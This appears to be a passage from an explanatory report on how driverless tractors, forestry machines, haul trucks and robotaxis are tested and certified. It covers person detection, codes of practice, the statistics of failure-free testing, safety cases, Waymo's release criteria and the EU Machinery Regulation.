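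The German machinery makers' association, VDMA, is trying to turn such methods into common guidelines. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) describes a working group on human detection that is listing the quantities to measure, the accuracy to require and the test objects to use. The group works partly from a description of the conditions in which farm machines operate. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) proposes a framework for such descriptions, which in effect state the permitted operating conditions. A buyer could use one to check that the manufacturer had tested the tractor in every permitted condition, including at night in standing maize if the manual allows that.

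### Two ways to keep a person involved

Deere relies mainly on cameras. When it launched its first driverless tractor in 2022, it said the tractor used six pairs of stereo cameras and classified each image in about 100 milliseconds, which matches the 10 images a second in the example. The kit it announced in January 2025 puts 16 cameras on its largest tractor for an all-round view. Deere said the new kit judges depth better at long range, which lets the tractor go faster and pull more equipment. It added lidar to its orchard tractor because of the dense canopy.

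The farmer can follow the work and view images through a phone app. Besides releasing the system gradually, Deere limits the task. It began with tillage, where the soil is mostly bare and there is little to hide a person from view. Tillage is also a sensible place to start because a tractor that stops for an hour sets the farmer back an hour but doesn't ruin a crop.

Carbon Robotics, a Seattle company, announced a kit in March 2025 that makes existing tractors autonomous. Its staff supervise the tractors from a remote operations centre and step in when one meets an obstacle. The farmer doesn't have to check the tractor when it stops, and the staff get far more practice at these checks than any farmer would.

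A remote supervisor can deal with false stops better than with people the detector misses. If one supervisor watched 20 tractors with 3.6 needless stops each, they would have to deal with a stop about every eight minutes. Between stops, they would be no more likely than a mine's controller to notice someone in the field in time, so the detector still has to find that person. Neither company's announcement gave a rate of missed people, so outsiders can see how each company limits the risk but not how much risk remains.

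### Codes of practice for the farm

Grain Producers Australia adapted its *Code of Practice Agricultural Mobile Field Machinery with Autonomous Functions in Australia* (2021) from the Western Australian mining code, with contributions from AGCO, CNH, Deere and Kubota. It keeps the mining code's overall criterion, that the work should be at least as safe as it is with drivers, and its advice on commissioning and starting small.

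The code is adapted to how farms buy machinery. It gives dealers their own duties, including helping to assess whether a machine suits a particular farm, which makes sense because the dealer may be the only expert who ever visits. Its list of people at risk includes farm visitors, the general public and passengers. On public roads, a person must have the machine in full view and under control at all times. The code treats tillage, spraying and haymaking as better suited to autonomy because they need only simple monitoring. Planting and harvesting are more complex and leave less time to recover from a problem.

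Other parts of the code fit a mining company better than a family farm. Grain Producers Australia calls for a ten-section project management plan and for commitment from "the board and senior management". One appendix states that a farm "must" have the plan, a word the code reserves for legal requirements, while another only recommends it. Farms also have to report less than mines did. The code applies the same incident-reporting rules whether or not a machine has a driver, whereas Western Australian mines had to report any driverless truck that failed to stop on command. A tractor that ignored a stop command in an empty field might never appear in official records.

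Britain's code, BS 8646, covers ground-based machines on farms and in greenhouses and polytunnels. BSI's *Use of autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture* (2023) addresses it mainly to owners and operators, with guidance on risk management, farm layout, training and maintenance. BSI explains in *Supporting the adoption of autonomous farming machinery* that it saw a gap because design standards were mature but farmers were slow to adopt the machines. It hopes the code will encourage much wider use, especially on small farms.

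Promoting a machine and making it safe are partly compatible aims, since farmers who understand a machine will use it both more and better. The aims conflict when the right advice is to keep a driver in the cab. That is most likely on a field with a public path, where a farm cannot train everyone who walks through. The committee included the Ramblers, a walkers' charity, alongside Deere and JCB, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *NEW GUIDANCE LAUNCHES TO SUPPORT SAFE AND SECURE USE OF CROP ROBOTS* (2023). Walkers therefore had some say in the general advice, but each farmer still has to decide whether their tractor can work beside a particular path.

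## What would a driverless forestry machine have to show?

People are harder to detect in a forest than beside a ploughed field, because a walker may be standing behind a tree a few metres from a machine that is swinging a log. ISO 18497 doesn't apply to forestry, and few forest companies control who enters the way mines do.

In the Nordic method of logging, a harvester fells the trees and cuts them into logs. A forwarder follows, loads the logs with a crane and carries them to the roadside. On steep slopes, companies also use winch-assisted machines, which are attached to a cable that helps hold them on the hill. None of these machines yet does its everyday work without a person in control. In *Digital Solutions for Forestry*, a collection of results from the European research project AGRARSENSE, Saloniemi (2026) attributes this largely to regulation and to how unpredictable forests are.

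### On sale, in pilots and in the laboratory

Forestry machine manufacturers sell systems that assist the driver. *Discovering Global Automation & Robotics Relevant to Australia's Forestry Needs* (Holmes, Hsiao and Thompson, 2026) lists crane control, stability aids and cameras from Komatsu, Ponsse, John Deere, Tigercat and others, all of which leave the driver in charge. A newer system from Nordic Forestry Automation maps individual trees with lidar and cameras and advises the harvester's driver during thinning.

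Remote operation is at the pilot stage. Kodama lets an operator drive a skidder, which drags felled trees, from hundreds of kilometres away. Holmes and colleagues place both this and remotely operated yarders, which haul logs up a slope by cable, at level 6 to 7 on the nine-level readiness scale. Skogforsk, Sweden's forestry research institute, has a standard Komatsu forwarder with a remote-control module for its experiments, according to Forest Machine Magazine's *The next step in the automation of forestry machines*.

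| Machine | On sale | Remotely operated | Research or concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder | Crane and stability aids | Skogforsk's research machine | Driverless driving and loading |
| Harvester | Crane and cutting aids, thinning advice | Early radio-controlled models that never caught on | Driving up to standing trees and gripping them |
| Skidder | Models with a driver | Kodama's pilots | More autonomy planned |
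| Winch and cable machines | Levelling and stability aids for steep ground | Yarders in pilots or early sales | A log carrier that followed its own winch cable |

The prototype log carrier from the company Konrad sensed the tension in its cable and drove forwards or backwards along it. The cable solved the navigation problem, but Konrad doesn't sell the machine.

Log trucks are further ahead because they run on roads. In Canada, driverless trucks have followed a human-driven one over thousands of kilometres of forest road. Kodiak, which had 20 driverless trucks at work by the end of 2025, announced a log-hauling pilot in Alberta in May 2026. Global Wood's *Kodiak AI bringing autonomous trucks to Canada's logging industry* (2026) reports that the pilot's results will inform any later driverless service. For off-road machines, Forest Machine Magazine's *Forestry Automation Trends* predicts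 "assistance before autonomy", and casts doubt on whether systems designed for tidy Scandinavian stands will be much use on a short, awkward site in Wales.

### Twenty-one logs out of 24

The best-documented driverless trial used a forwarder built at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. La Hera, Mendoza-Trejo and colleagues tested it on a clear-cut area of 40 by 30 metres (*Exploring the feasibility of autonomous forestry operations*, 2024). A person set the route by entering four satellite coordinates. The machine followed it at 2.3 km/h, looked for logs with a stereo camera, stopped beside each log, lowered itself for stability and loaded the log onto a trailer.

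The machine detected 23 of the 24 logs and loaded 21. It failed to grip two others because it had misjudged their positions by about 70 centimetres, half the width of the open grapple. This is a good result for a first trial, but the conditions were favourable. The log detector was trained on 1,700 photographs of birch logs, all taken at the same site in dry weather. The researchers also had to lay the logs at an angle to the route because the machine couldn't control the rotation of its grapple.

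The trial provides almost no evidence about safety around people. The machine had no obstacle avoidance, and its main safeguard was a wireless emergency stop. The stop was separate from the control computers, which was sound practice because a software fault could not disable it, but somebody had to be watching the machine to use it.

When Luleå University of Technology (2021) announced the trial, it described everyday use as "still many years away". Its researchers have since shown the machine loading logs along a short route at a forestry fair. *New Tests on Autonomous Forest Machine Yield Promising Results* (Luleå University of Technology, 2024) describes a test in which the machine was held in dynamometers, which measure force, while a digital model supplied realistic loads. Results from Sweden may not apply elsewhere. According to Scientific American, nearly all Swedish forests are managed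 for logging and have well-identified paths, whereas American loggers also work in natural stands.

### A slow machine with a long arm

A forwarder is much easier to stop than a haul truck. At 5 km/h, with a one-second response time and braking of 2 m/s², it stops in less than 2 metres. But the crane in the Swedish trial reaches 9 metres, so a parked forwarder can still hit someone. The grapple hangs freely from the crane, so an abrupt stop may swing a log towards the person the machine stopped for. Onboard detection from tractors could be reused, but it would have to cover the crane's whole reach plus the length of the log. A manufacturer would also need to measure how far a full load swings after an emergency stop, including on a slope.

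Stopping the wheels may not be enough on steep or soft ground, where a machine can slide or tip with its brakes on. Mines close wet ramps, and forest companies could keep driverless machines off risky ground. Komatsu's forestry arm, Komatsu Forest, is developing a planning tool that uses data on terrain, wetlands and ditches to avoid soft ground, but a map cannot show the effects of recent rain. *FORWARD* (2025) provides some of the data needed to check such plans. It includes recordings of a Komatsu forwarder's speed, position and movement at two rough Swedish sites, with laser scans of the terrain. A driver chose the routes, so the recordings probably include little ground where a machine would overturn. The manufacturer of a winch-assisted machine would also have to show what happens if the cable or its anchor fails.

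Felling needs a larger protected area. The tallest trees on one of the Finnish sites in Saloniemi's collection are 23 metres high, and one that could fall in any direction would endanger a circle of about 1,660 square metres. The most plausible protection is a temporary controlled zone, where the harvester stops its saw if anyone enters. AGRARSENSE avoided the problem by having a human drive the harvester.

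Another hazard is chain shot, when the saw chain breaks and throws pieces at high speed. Forest Machine Magazine states that the risk can be reduced but the hazard cannot be eliminated. Removing the driver protects the person who is usually nearest, but it also removes someone who might notice a walker in line with the saw. A controlled zone would have to extend as far as the pieces can fly, and onboard detection would have to find people before each cut, because no sensor can help once the chain has broken. The AGRARSENSE simulator cannot test this because its virtual harvester doesn't saw.

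AirForestry, a Swedish company, wants to fell trees with a drone and fly them out, which would put the timber above people's heads. Amir (2026), in *This 20-foot drone fells trees and flies them out of the woods*, reports that the AI the business depends on has not been used outside the test field.

### Finding a person among the trees

The most relevant published test of person detection in a forest took place in a simulator. Researchers from Lapland University of Applied Sciences and RISE, a Swedish research institute, modelled a real forest at Vindeln in northern Sweden from drone images and laser scans. They sent a virtual shuttle along a forest road at about 5 km/h and placed a person in its path. The shuttle's software triggered an emergency stop if it detected the person or if its uncertainty about the camera images was too high.

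Saloniemi reports that the software detected the person in all 50 runs. It sent the stop command an average of 73 milliseconds after detection, and the shuttle stopped an average of 12.1 metres short of the person.

Fifty runs cannot rule out a dangerous detector. One that missed 1 person in 20 would have about an 8% chance of completing 50 independent runs without a miss. All the runs were in clear daylight, and the averages don't show the closest stop. The results also leave out the rate of needless stops, so they don't show whether the shuttle would be usable.

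The team checked whether the simulated camera images resembled real ones. Colours matched acceptably in most seasons, but less well in autumn because the virtual trees didn't shed leaves or change colour unevenly. The team then improved the trees. The next step would be to repeat the runs at the real Vindeln, with mannequins behind trunks, in rain and at dusk, and see whether the simulator had predicted the misses.

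AGRARSENSE also planned to use a drone to spot people hidden from the forwarder by boulders or banks, but trees could block the drone's view. In a separate mapping study in Saloniemi's collection, software detected about 540 trees per hectare in drone photographs of a site where people on the ground had measured 1,000. The researchers suspected that the camera could not see the ground beneath dense canopies. A person standing there would probably be hidden too. The drone should work better over a clear-cut, where the forwarder's own sensors also have their best view.

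### Lost satellites and silent radios

A controlled zone depends on accurate positioning. In La Hera's clear-cut, satellite positioning was accurate to within 10 centimetres, but in dense forest the error can be a large fraction of a metre, or more, so a boundary drawn one metre from a footpath would offer little protection there.

Lidar can help a machine find its position from the trees around it. *HEAP* (2021) describes a walking excavator, with wheels on movable legs, that used lidar in a forest because satellite positioning was unreliable there. An operator stayed in the cab for safety but did not touch the controls. *Localization in Unstructured Environments* (2020) developed lidar positioning for forwarders, using data from one driven by a person. In *DigiForest* (2026), a four-legged robot surveyed Swiss forest plots on its own and corrected its map by recognising places it had already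 passed. These projects make navigation under trees look feasible, but a manufacturer would also have to show how often the machine is in the wrong place without detecting the error.

Poor radio coverage is a problem for remote supervision. A haul truck stops when it loses contact, but a forest machine under the same rule might be stopped for much of the day. Kodama combines satellite and radio links, but its operators see only what the cameras show. As with tractors, remote staff could check a stopped machine but couldn't replace onboard detection. A buyer would need records of radio outages and delays from real logging sites to judge how well remote supervision would work.

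The public is the hardest group to protect with a zone. In Sweden and Finland, people have a broad right to walk in forests, and many go to pick berries and mushrooms. A company can put signs and tape around a small site for a few days, but it cannot assume that everyone will obey them. It could count how many people cross the tape at sites where the machines still have drivers, to learn how heavily it has to rely on onboard detection.

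### Why a safe forwarder has to be a secure one

A manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that a machine meets European Union health and safety requirements. *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (Mohamad, Avula and colleagues, 2024) examines what making that declaration would take for AGRARSENSE's planned worksite, which would have a driverless forwarder, human-driven harvesters and a drone.

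Manufacturers usually make the case more easily by following harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet its law. In 2024 there were none for the new Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in early 2027. Nor was there a forestry standard for safety functions that rely on AI and complex sensors. Mohamad and colleagues therefore proposed to build the case from several pieces of work:

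- Assess the risks of the whole worksite, borrowing methods from standards for machinery, cars and industrial networks.
- Adapt ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, to forestry machines.
- Check that simulated sensors, weather, terrain and human movement are realistic enough for training and testing.
- Combine the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument like a safety case, with separate but coordinated parts for safety, cybersecurity and AI.

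The safety argument should include cybersecurity, because a performance level doesn't cover an attacker, who can choose the worst moment. Suppose someone is standing behind a boulder where only the drone can see them. If an attacker jams the radio, the forwarder can stop because it no longer receives the drone's messages. If the attacker forges an "all clear", the forwarder keeps driving, even though every component is working.

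Security measures can also affect safety. If checking that a warning is genuine delays it by one second, the forwarder travels another 1.4 metres at 5 km/h. Poor network coverage may also delay a software update that fixes a known weakness.

A designer could let the drone order a stop but never give permission to proceed. A forged "all clear" would then have no effect, but an attacker who blocked a warning while letting routine messages through could still cause an accident. The link must therefore be secure unless the forwarder's own sensors are good enough to protect people without the drone.

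The argument for treating safety and security together is strong, but little evidence from forestry supports it. Mohamad and colleagues found hardly any research on cybersecurity in forestry, and nothing relevant on the websites of the commercial products they checked. They listed forestry's special features with the help of ten experts, only two of whom came from forestry. They turned to mining for likely attacks, because researchers there had studied jammed signals, false satellite positions and attacks that disconnect trucks from Wi-Fi. They also acknowledged that industry had done little to validate security assurance cases.

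AGRARSENSE, which ended in February 2026, made progress on testing with its simulator and the 50 runs, but the runs relied on the shuttle's own cameras and did not test the drone or an attack on its link. RISE was a partner in the project, and its researcher Ramana Reddy Avula co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the account of the runs, although Saloniemi presents RISE's validation as an independent perspective.

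Komatsu Forest, which led the project's forestry work, has shown a concept machine that detects people in its safety zone and steers itself along a set route while the driver works the crane. Peter Assarsson, the company's head of strategic research, says in Komatsu Forest's *A glimpse into the future* that "extensive testing" remains before the company can offer these functions as an option. Some of that testing could happen during ordinary work, with a driver on board to stop for anyone the detector misses and a recorder to log each miss.

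## How much testing is enough, and what must argument supply?

"Extensive testing" could mean a month or half a century, depending on how rare a failure the tests have to rule out. If a haul truck fails dangerously λ times an hour on average, its chance of running for n hours without such a failure is e^(−λn). A tester who has seen n clean hours can reject any failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. At the boundary λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is:

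λ = 3/n

Engineers call this the rule of three. The truck's brakes need performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone takes about 3 million hours without a failure. The table assumes that each truck works 6,000 hours a year.

| Limit to show | Failure-free hours | 10 trucks | 100 trucks | 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per million hours (level c) | 1 million | 17 years | 20 months | 2 months |
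| 1 per million hours (level d) | 3 million | 50 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1 per 10 million hours (level e) | 30 million | 500 years | 50 years | 5 years |

These are the best cases, with no dangerous failures. One such failure raises the level d requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Komatsu took 18 years from its first driverless system to commission 1,000 of its largest trucks, so a manufacturer must decide to release a truck long before it has a fleet that could produce the evidence in six months.

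### Which hours count?

The rule assumes that the test hours are representative of the hours to come. Suppose the roads were wet for 2% of the 3 million hours. The truck then has only 60,000 hours on wet roads without a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is one in 20,000 hours, fifty times the level d limit. A mine in a rainy region should plan with the wet-road figure.

The software also has to stay the same. If the supplier updates it every three months, even 1,000 trucks can't finish the six-month count on one version. Engineers can add up hours from different versions only if they can argue that each new version is no worse than the last.

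Finally, the test hours have to be independent. A thousand trucks that keep passing the same well-lit bend don't provide a thousand independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models an assessor who has some doubt about independence. As failure-free tests accumulate, that doubt eventually undermines the assessor's confidence in the software, because one would expect a very long run without failures either from good software or from tests that repeat each other.

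Even a fair sample can contain little useful evidence, because an hour on an empty road does not test whether the truck stops for people. Someone also has to record failures in enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs that count failures without separating misses from false alarms can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, a safety monitor makes two needless interventions and misses two real dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not distinguish this result from four missed dangers.

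### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, made this argument famous for road vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on those measures.

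Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. That would cut the haul truck's testing from 3 million hours to about 700,000, but a truck exactly at the limit would then pass the test half the time.

When they wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By June 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found a 68% reduction in a broader set of crashes, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

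This is strong evidence that the cars prevent injuries where they operate, but it does not refute Kalra and Paddock, because most of it came after release. In 2020, when Waymo was expanding its driverless service in Phoenix, it had driven 20 million miles, about 7% of Kalra and Paddock's figure. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) states that most of those miles had a trained operator in the driver's seat. The later miles were driven with many software versions and, as Quartz (2026) notes, only on pre-mapped urban roads. Miles in different cities are also not equally risky. The rate of serious crashes among human drivers is nearly four times as high in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark as in its Phoenix one.

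### What is earlier evidence worth?

Something besides road miles had to justify the release in Phoenix. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out how much other evidence can contribute. Their assessor starts with a confidence θ that the machine already meets an engineering target ε, which is much stricter than the limit p that the tests have to show. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption that fits this belief. For a test with no failures, the amount of testing needed for 95% confidence is approximately:

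n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

If the target is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, a starting confidence of 90% that the car meets it reduces RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, and a starting confidence of 10% increases them to 476 million. For the haul truck, with p at one failure per million hours and ε at a hundredth of that, the same formula gives about 750,000 hours at 90% starting confidence and 5.2 million hours at 10%.

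The assessor could base a high starting confidence on a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, or on the record of similar systems. This reduces the testing required, but the reduction depends heavily on a judgement. At a starting confidence of 95%, the formula requires no testing, so whoever sets the starting confidence can determine how much testing is done.

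Software updates show the value of a good argument more clearly. Suppose a developer changes the software after a car has completed its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, far more than the old version did, because the strong initial belief applied only to the old version.

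Zhao and colleagues also suggest that industrial and farm vehicles in restricted areas may have targets loose enough for developers to test. In their example, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough to show a rate below one failure per 1,000 miles. That is too little driving to verify the haul truck's brakes. A truck averaging 20 km/h covers 1,000 miles in about 80 hours, and even level a, the weakest, requires an average of at least 10,000 hours between dangerous failures.

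### Getting more evidence from each hour

Engineers can get more data by testing components separately. A type of brake valve used on 500 conventional trucks accumulates 3 million hours of use in a year. Those hours support a claim about the valve, but not about the wiring between the valve and the driverless controller.

Manufacturers can also cause faults deliberately, as in ISO's tests for tractors, instead of waiting for them. If a sensor fails twice in a million hours, one truck would take about 80 years, on average, to have a failure. Fault injection doesn't show how often sensors fail, and it covers only the faults that someone thought to cause.

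Manufacturers can stage encounters with people in the same way. If somebody is in the truck's path once every 100 hours, one million hours contain 10,000 encounters, so the truck must miss fewer than 1 person in 10,000 to meet the level d figure. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 mannequin trials without a miss, or 300 days at 100 trials a day, which is expensive but possible.

Simulation makes it easy to run a very large number of tests. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 500 times its real mileage. But if simulated dust is easier to see through than real dust, a billion runs will all contain the same error. As with the forest simulator, the best check is whether the simulator predicts the misses that occur in real trials. A match in dust supports only the simulator's results in dust, so engineers need a separate comparison for fog.

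Testers also have to decide which scenarios to run. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates criteria for overall statistical performance from criteria for particular scenarios, and it requires developers to make an argument about the risk in both known and unknown scenarios. How often new scenarios turn up is a useful indicator of how complete the list is, and Waymo uses it for situations that could cause severe injury. If a mine's recordings show a new kind of dangerous encounter every week, its list is far from complete. Salako and Muhammad cite criticism that scenario testing still needs firmer rules on when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk.

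In shadow running, a human drives the truck while the software makes decisions without controlling it. Because these decisions don't change what happens next, engineers can often check them against the later recording. If the software would have driven on and the recording shows a person in the road, the software missed that person. Shadow running cannot show where the truck would have ended up if the software had driven it for several minutes.

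Supervised running fills that gap by letting the software drive while a person stands ready to take over. But if the supervisor brakes, nobody sees whether the truck would have stopped by itself, so engineers have to reconstruct that outcome. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety claims on a falling number of takeovers. The number may have fallen because the software improved or because the supervisor came to trust it.

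Near misses are more common than injuries and can reveal a problem earlier, but they are good evidence only about dangers that somebody records. A truck that repeatedly stops two metres from a water cart produces plenty of data about braking, but if it fails to detect a crouching fitter as it passes, its log may contain nothing unusual.

Some uncertainty will remain at release. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose that a developer show an acceptable expected level of safety, then rely on strong feedback from use to reduce the uncertainty. The rule of three shows how slowly a fleet would have to grow without other evidence. After n hours without a failure, the data are still compatible with an average of three failures in the next n hours. To reduce that average to 0.3, the next stage could be only a tenth as long as all the testing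 so far. Starting small limits the harm, but the people near the first trucks still bear the uncertainty, and they need a better reason to accept it than the developer's plan to learn from use.

### A safety case for one truck

The developer sets out that reason in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims about the system, facts that serve as evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. A claim accepted without support is an assumption.

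The claim that the truck does not strike a person in the operating zone is too vague to test, so the first step is to make it precise: at this mine, with software version 7 and at speeds up to 40 km/h, the truck fails to stop for a person in its path less than once per million hours. Four smaller claims could support this one.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People are in a truck's path no more than once every 100 hours | Gate records, site audits and video | The records include everyone who gets out of a vehicle |
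| The truck detects them in time | 30,000 mannequin trials without a miss | The trials resemble real encounters |
| It stops before reaching them | Braking tests and the level d calculation | The road has at least as much grip as in the tests |
| It stops if part of this system fails | Fault injection | The truck can detect the fault |

The argument for the four smaller claims is that a moving truck can hit someone only if that person is in its path and the truck fails to detect them or fails to stop. Bloomfield and colleagues would ask for a further claim explaining why those four are sufficient. They are not sufficient, because none of them covers a parked truck starting up with a fitter beside its wheel, so the case needs a fifth.

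Detection is the weakest step. Suppose only 300 of the 30,000 trials used a crouching mannequin in dust. By the rule of three, the miss rate for crouching people could be as high as 1%. At a mine, people are often on foot because something has broken down, and they may well be crouching beside it. If half of all encounters are with crouching people, the truck could miss 50 people per million hours, while the claim allows less than one.

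More trials would help, but reducing the number of encounters may be cheaper. The mine could require nearby trucks to stop and stay stopped before anyone gets out of a vehicle. If that cut encounters by a factor of fifty, the worst case would fall to about one miss per million hours, which is roughly the limit. The claim would then depend less on the detector and more on whether people follow the rule at the end of a night shift, and the mine would have to check that they do.

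Each company therefore needs its own case. In Adler and Klaes's description, a component supplier makes claims about the component, the manufacturer about the machine's intended use, and the operating company about its actual use. The cases can fit together, with one company's assumption becoming a claim that another must prove. Here, the detector supplier might assume that nobody crouches within 30 metres of a moving truck, and the mine would have to accept that condition or reject the detector.

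### UL 4600 and the York methods

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for a safety case of this kind and for independent assessment. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the case should address, and a reviewer working through these lists would have a good chance of noticing the parked truck. But UL 4600 does not set a pass mark for safety, so two manufacturers could both conform to it while their products carry very different levels of residual risk.

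The University of York's methods give more help with building the argument. AMLAS, its method for machine-learned components, runs from the component's safety requirements through data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. For the person detector, the developer would have to justify the mix of training images, including how many show people crouching in dust. The team that trains the model has no access to the final verification data, so it can't tune the detector to pass.

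A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings, including what happens when the machine leaves its permitted operating conditions. The truck needs both methods because even a perfect detector would not help if the truck kept driving with dust covering its cameras.

### How Waymo approves a release

The most detailed public account of a release decision concerns road vehicles. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before approving a new combination of software, vehicle and service.

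| Area | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Driving | Collision avoidance tests; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; road rules; behaviour near vulnerable road users; high-severity risks |
| Known problems and operations | Worst plausible severity of each bug; management of open risks; monitoring in the field |

Several of these criteria would transfer well to a mine. Waymo's collision avoidance tests compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo predicts its collision rate from real and simulated crashes and near misses, and the reviewers also look for regressions from earlier releases. Under the "impeded progress" criterion, Waymo treats needless stops as a safety matter because a stationary car can cause a crash.

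Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each review. The owner of each test method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders recommends whether to approve the release, and a safety board decides. The board can approve a release with limits, such as a gradual rollout, a cap on the fleet's mileage or a different share of miles for each city. A mine could likewise approve five trucks on dry roads for 10,000 hours before considering the rest.

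Waymo does not combine the twelve results into a single risk figure, because it thinks a complete numerical total cannot yet be achieved. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release. This leaves the board considerable discretion. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) calls the level of detail disclosed unprecedented for the industry, but Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, publish none of the targets. Outsiders can now see what the company considers, but not how close a particular release came to failing.

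### Who argues that the truck is unsafe?

A team that has to show a truck is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. In her view, safety analysis should look for ways the system is unsafe.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for decades. They treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise and missed the fire hazard it should have uncovered.

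Bloomfield and colleagues try to prevent this by writing reasons to doubt a claim, which they call "defeaters", into the case. Some defeaters, such as the shortage of crouching mannequins in the trials, weaken the support for a claim. Others, such as a recording of the truck driving through a crouching mannequin, are evidence that the claim is false. The team has to answer each defeater or accept less confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the original, and they invited outside experts to workshops to look for defeaters in their own templates.

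This makes doubts harder to forget, but someone still has to decide when an answer is good enough. Methods for calculating how much confidence remains are, in their words, "very much a research topic", and in many cases people simply judge that the doubts no longer matter.

Certified safety experts who did not develop or run Waymo's release process lead the writing of its safety case. The specialists responsible for each method check that the case describes their work correctly, and another independent reviewer looks for bias. All these reviewers are inside the company, however, so the arrangement protects better against a team's attachment to its own work than against pressure on the whole company to launch.

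The mine could hire outsiders to write the case against the haul truck's safety, and let them use the test area and a mannequin on a dusty afternoon. Their fee should not depend on whether the truck passes.

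## What does the law require, and when does an update reopen the decision?

The haul truck may need an outside check before sale, depending on where the company sells it. In the European Union (EU), the manufacturer usually declares for itself that the machine meets the law, though an outside body assesses some safety functions that use machine learning. The United States has no general approval step and relies on workplace rules and lawsuits. Australia puts a legal duty of safety on everyone who designs, makes or supplies the machine. Legislators wrote much of this law for machines that leave the factory finished, so it is hard to apply to a truck that gets new software every three months.

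### The manufacturer's own declaration

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design it to meet the Regulation's health and safety requirements, compile a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity, which makes the manufacturer legally responsible for the machine's compliance. It must keep the file for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance.

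Most machines, including haul trucks, need no outside assessment. One exception is a machine with a safety function that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government for such work, must assess that function, but not the rest of the machine. The phrase clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning at the mine, but it is debatable whether it covers one that the manufacturer trains and then freezes before sale.

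In *Joint industry position*, industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone this outside assessment by at least 24 months. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, opposed the delay and explained that the 24 months would start only once the official guidance was final. The associations have a point, since a company cannot easily prepare for an assessment whose scope is unsettled. But a delay would remove the outside check from the safety functions that engineers least know how to verify.

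Manufacturers also had no harmonised standards to follow under the Regulation in April 2026, because the Commission had not yet published its first decision listing them, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). Without them, a manufacturer can still sign, but it has to argue more of the case itself. If current technology does not allow a machine to meet every objective in the Regulation, the design must come as close as possible.

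The Regulation largely excludes farm and forestry tractors because a separate EU law requires an authority to approve each type of tractor before sale. The Regulation does cover machinery mounted on a tractor, and field robots that aren't tractors. A company selling a driverless tractor with a mounted sprayer may have to comply with both laws.

### What a supervisor may do from a distance

Under the Regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment requires it. A mine that marks its zone with signs and requires permission to enter would struggle to show that the zone is enclosed, so its trucks would probably also need onboard detection.

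A remote supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are operational. This addresses the danger of restarting a truck without knowing who is beside it. The truck's control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, so a supervisor who orders it to start shouldn't be able to override the detector.

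If the supervisory function is off, the machine must not be able to operate. That could be a serious restriction in forestry, where radio coverage is poor.

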